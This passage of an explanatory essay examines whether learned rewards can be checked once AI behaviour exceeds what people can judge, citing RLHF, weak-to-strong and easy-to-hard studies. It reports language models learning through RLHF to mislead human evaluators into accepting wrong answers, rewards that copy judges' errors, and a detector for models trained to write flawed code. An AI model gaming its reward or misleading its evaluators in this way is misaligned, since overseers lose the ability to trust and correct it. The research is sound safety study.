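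Smaller steps also don't stop training from reinforcing the judges' mistakes, because each round rewards whatever the last round's judges approved of. A patient's body, by contrast, doesn't learn to hide side effects from the doctors. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their review of reward hacking that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up sharing the same blind spots. Fresh comparisons correct an error only if the judges can recognise it. If they consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, every new round will strengthen the preference for confidence.

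## What can check a reward once behaviour is better than people can produce?

A learned reward is harder to check than a forecast in ecology or protein engineering, because the new measurements are usually people's judgements, which may become less reliable as the behaviour improves. An ecologist who doubts a forecast about toads can visit the site and look for them, and protein engineers can measure how strongly a new design binds. An unfamiliar site or protein is about as easy to measure as a familiar one.

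People can often judge behaviour correctly even when it is better than anything they could produce. In that range, new judgements can correct a learned reward. Once behaviour is also beyond what people can judge correctly, their judgements may confirm the reward's mistakes.

In the example of answers with varying detail, the best demonstration is at x = 5 and the true reward falls after x = 7. Suppose judges can't spot the faults in very detailed answers and always prefer the more detailed of two. If a developer collects their comparisons among answers at x = 7, 8, 9 and 10, the straight line ranks all six pairs the same way the judges do. But the true rewards are 49, 48, 45 and 40, so the line ranks every pair in the wrong order.

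A reward that copies the judges' mistakes has higher accuracy on new comparisons than one that is always right. If judges choose the better answer 60% of the time, the reward that is always right agrees with them on 60% of pairs, while the one that copies their mistakes agrees on all of them.

### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

The best-known evidence that people can judge more than they can do is a simulated backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons between clips one or two seconds long, which took less than an hour of human time. Demonstrating the move would have meant controlling the robot's joints by hand.

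*Preference Transformer* (2023) went further and taught the same robot a double backflip from 300 comparisons. People could judge the behaviour, but the paper reports that a reward that scored each moment separately failed to produce it, because such a reward couldn't account for the number of rotations.

Christiano and colleagues had no score for backflips, so they made the comparisons themselves and assessed the result by watching it. That is good enough for a backflip because people know what one looks like, but a judge may not know what a research plan looks like when it is better than any person could write.

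People can also misjudge behaviour that is well below the best human performance. In the video game Q\*bert, a policy trained on 5,500 human comparisons never got past the first level. A policy trained on comparisons calculated from the true score eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the human labels were probably the problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing to watch. There was only one run with human judges, but the crowd workers who ranked T-REX's demonstrations also did little better than chance in one game.

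Christiano and colleagues allowed for errors by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. The Bradley-Terry probability P then becomes 0.9P + 0.05, so the better clip wins at most 95% of comparisons, however much higher its reward is. This correction accounts for lapses of attention, but not for mistakes that most judges make in the same direction.

### How often raters are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured such mistakes on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The 35 reading evaluators were experienced readers,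 and the ten programming evaluators were students who knew Python.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. The table shows the percentage of their judgements that were wrong. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the learned reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
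|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, a stand-in for human checks | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Adding more evaluators would have made this worse. If five people each independently had a 58.5% chance of being wrong about every answer, their majority would be wrong about 66% of the time.

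Carelessness doesn't explain why evaluators made more errors. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of them made more errors after the model was trained. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the outputs did become more correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the learned or substitute reward rather than in reinforcement learning.

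For programming, that reward was whether a program passed the two simplest of the available tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness. A developer who validated this reward against people's judgements would therefore have found it almost as good as a second evaluator.

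A detector based on the model's internal activity didn't help either. This kind of detector had achieved an AUC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was not much better than chance on the programs in this study.

These figures measure the reliability of quick judgements, not the limit of human judgement. Three to five people without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could judge them. The models had only 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones. Many reward models learn from even quicker judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also showed that the judging ceiling isn't fixed, because optimisation made the answers to the same questions harder to judge.

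Developers can use the same design to test how far to trust their own raters. They withhold a known answer and count how often the raters accept a wrong one. This requires tasks where somebody knows the answer.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers can't count errors that nobody can detect, so they imitate the situation with tasks that they can grade. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a small language model. They trained this teacher on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger student on those labels, mistakes included. To see what the student could have achieved, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. The main result is the share of the gap recovered:

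share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

- "Student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the teacher's labels.
- "Teacher" is the accuracy of the small model.
- "Ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels.

If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half when it learned language tasks from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. Encouraging it to make confident predictions, even where it disagreed with the teacher, raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%. But the results for reward modelling, the task that matters most here, were "particularly poor". Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

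A student model can outperform its teacher if it already has more knowledge than the teacher does. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked, and training on even unreliable labels can draw out that knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which analyses this process in small networks that learn a reward, describes it as eliciting latent knowledge. If that explanation is right, unreliable labels won't help much when the student has no relevant knowledge to elicit.

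### Learning from easier problems

People may also be able to label easy problems reliably but not hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on competition mathematics at difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions at levels 1 to 5. A policy with 34 billion parameters that had learned only from easy problems got 52.5% of the test problems right when such a reward model was used to choose among 1,024 solutions to each. Policies of the same size that had also learned only from easy problems got at most 46.0% with majority voting over 256 solutions and no reward model.

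They also used the reward to train a smaller policy, which reached 34.0%. Policies trained this way sometimes did better than ones trained on demonstrations from all five levels, which were supposed to be the ceiling, so Sun and colleagues chose not to report a share of the gap recovered.

The reward models learned to judge both individual steps and final answers, which probably helped. A hard solution may be mostly a longer series of steps that also occur in easy solutions, so scoring it is closer to combination extrapolation than to range extrapolation. As with the protein designs, this advantage may not carry over to essays.

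### Results from 2026

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave the weak-teacher problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents then worked for five days and cost about $18,000. The table compares the agents' results with the earlier ones. It includes two of their results on other tasks, from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

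| Experiment | Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, plain training | Language tasks | about 50% |
| Burns and colleagues, encouraging confidence | Language tasks | nearly 80% |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues, best human effort | Chat preferences | 23% |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents' best method | Chat preferences | 97% |
| The same method | Checking mathematics | 94% |
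| The same method | Checking code | 47% |

The 97% is weaker evidence about supervision than it looks. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and after each submission they learned what share of the gap they had recovered. The researchers calculated that share from the correct labels, so the agents chose their methods using information that would be missing in the real case. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents had not developed the method on those tasks.

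After a method recovered 78% of the gap on chat preferences, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it at full scale on Claude Sonnet 4, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out enough of what the larger model knew, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether a reward model trained by a weak teacher still works on preferences from another source. They used six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each student reward model had 8 billion parameters and learned from one dataset, labelled by a teacher with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. With plain training, students fell 1.0 point short of the ceiling on the dataset they learned from and 6.4 points short on the others.

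Weak labels caused only about 1.2 points of that 6.4-point loss. Students trained on correct labels still lost 5.2 points because the dataset changed, so better judges would have prevented only a small part of the loss. Le and colleagues reduced the weak-label part to 0.2 points by keeping the student's internal representations close to those it had before training, but this couldn't remove the other 5.2. Some of those 5.2 points may reflect real disagreement between people, because the datasets' annotators had different preferences.

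Their results also show that the share of the gap recovered can be misleading when the gap is small. In one setting, the student beat its teacher by only 0.82 points but recovered about 1,000% of the gap, because the teacher and the ceiling were less than a tenth of a point apart.

### How the imitation differs from the real case

Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiments may be too easy. First, the student's initial training included a great deal of human text, with correct answers by people far more capable than the teacher. Nobody has written the equivalent for superhuman work, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to elicit. Second, the student had little exposure to the mistakes small language models make, but a superhuman student will be able to predict human mistakes very well. Copying the judge's errors could then be much easier than in these experiments.

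The larger difference for a learned reward is that these studies mostly measure accuracy on a fixed test set, without training a policy that could exploit the student's errors. Le and colleagues optimised only by choosing the best of four responses. The simulated robots described earlier failed with rewards that were over 90% accurate on held-out comparisons, so recovering 97% of a gap in accuracy doesn't show that a reward will withstand optimisation. Sun and colleagues trained policies on their reward, which makes their experiment a closer imitation in this respect, but people had already solved all of their hard problems, which were hard only for the model.

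### Checks that need no judge

Some tasks can be checked without relying on human judgement, so developers don't need to know where the judging ceiling is. Game results can show that a chess program is stronger than every human, even if no grandmaster understands its moves. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can check that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The checking program can do this without understanding why the proof works or being as capable as whoever found it.

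AI systems have used formal verification to go beyond what people had achieved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

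A learned reward can still help in the search for a proof by scoring which approaches look promising. If it overrates one, the search wastes time, but the checker won't accept an invalid proof. Essays have no equivalent checker, so an error of the same size in a reward for essays directly affects the finished work.

Each of these checks covers only part of what people want. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended, which is usually much easier than following the proof, and decide whether the theorem is interesting. Software tests are weaker because they cover only some inputs. The programming task described above had an average of 34 tests per problem, and training on two of them produced programs that people accepted more often but that weren't noticeably more correct. Optimisation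 can turn gaps in an outside check into failures, just as it does with a learned reward.

### Work without an outside check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by frontier agents. This suggests that experts can still easily judge such papers. Human judgement remains useful for this kind of work, provided that developers can afford to consult experts and give them enough time.

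Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the AI evaluation organisation METR found a similar difference in November 2026. The length of tasks that models can complete was still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff reportedly considered none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

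The last result matters for proposals to use AI to judge work that people can't judge reliably. A model that scores arguments less accurately than people do can't simply replace them as the judge. It might still help by pointing out errors for a person to confirm, since confirming an error is often easier than finding it. Researchers have tried having models write critiques, break a task into parts or debate each other in front of a judge. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues noted that most of this work had not tested whether these methods catch misleading errors. Their own evaluators could run the programs they were judging, but still judged them less accurately after the model was trained.

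Another hope is that judgement learned where answers can be checked will carry over to where they can't. Anthropic suggests that if its agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train models to evaluate "fuzzier" research. The results so far are a reason for caution. Sun and colleagues' rewards carried over from easy to hard problems within mathematics, but the best method Anthropic's agents found recovered only half as much of the gap on code as on mathematics. Le and colleagues' reward models lost accuracy even between one helpfulness dataset and another, or one harmlessness dataset and another. Moving from proofs to research plans is a much larger change, and only the judges the reward was supposed to surpass could confirm that it still worked.
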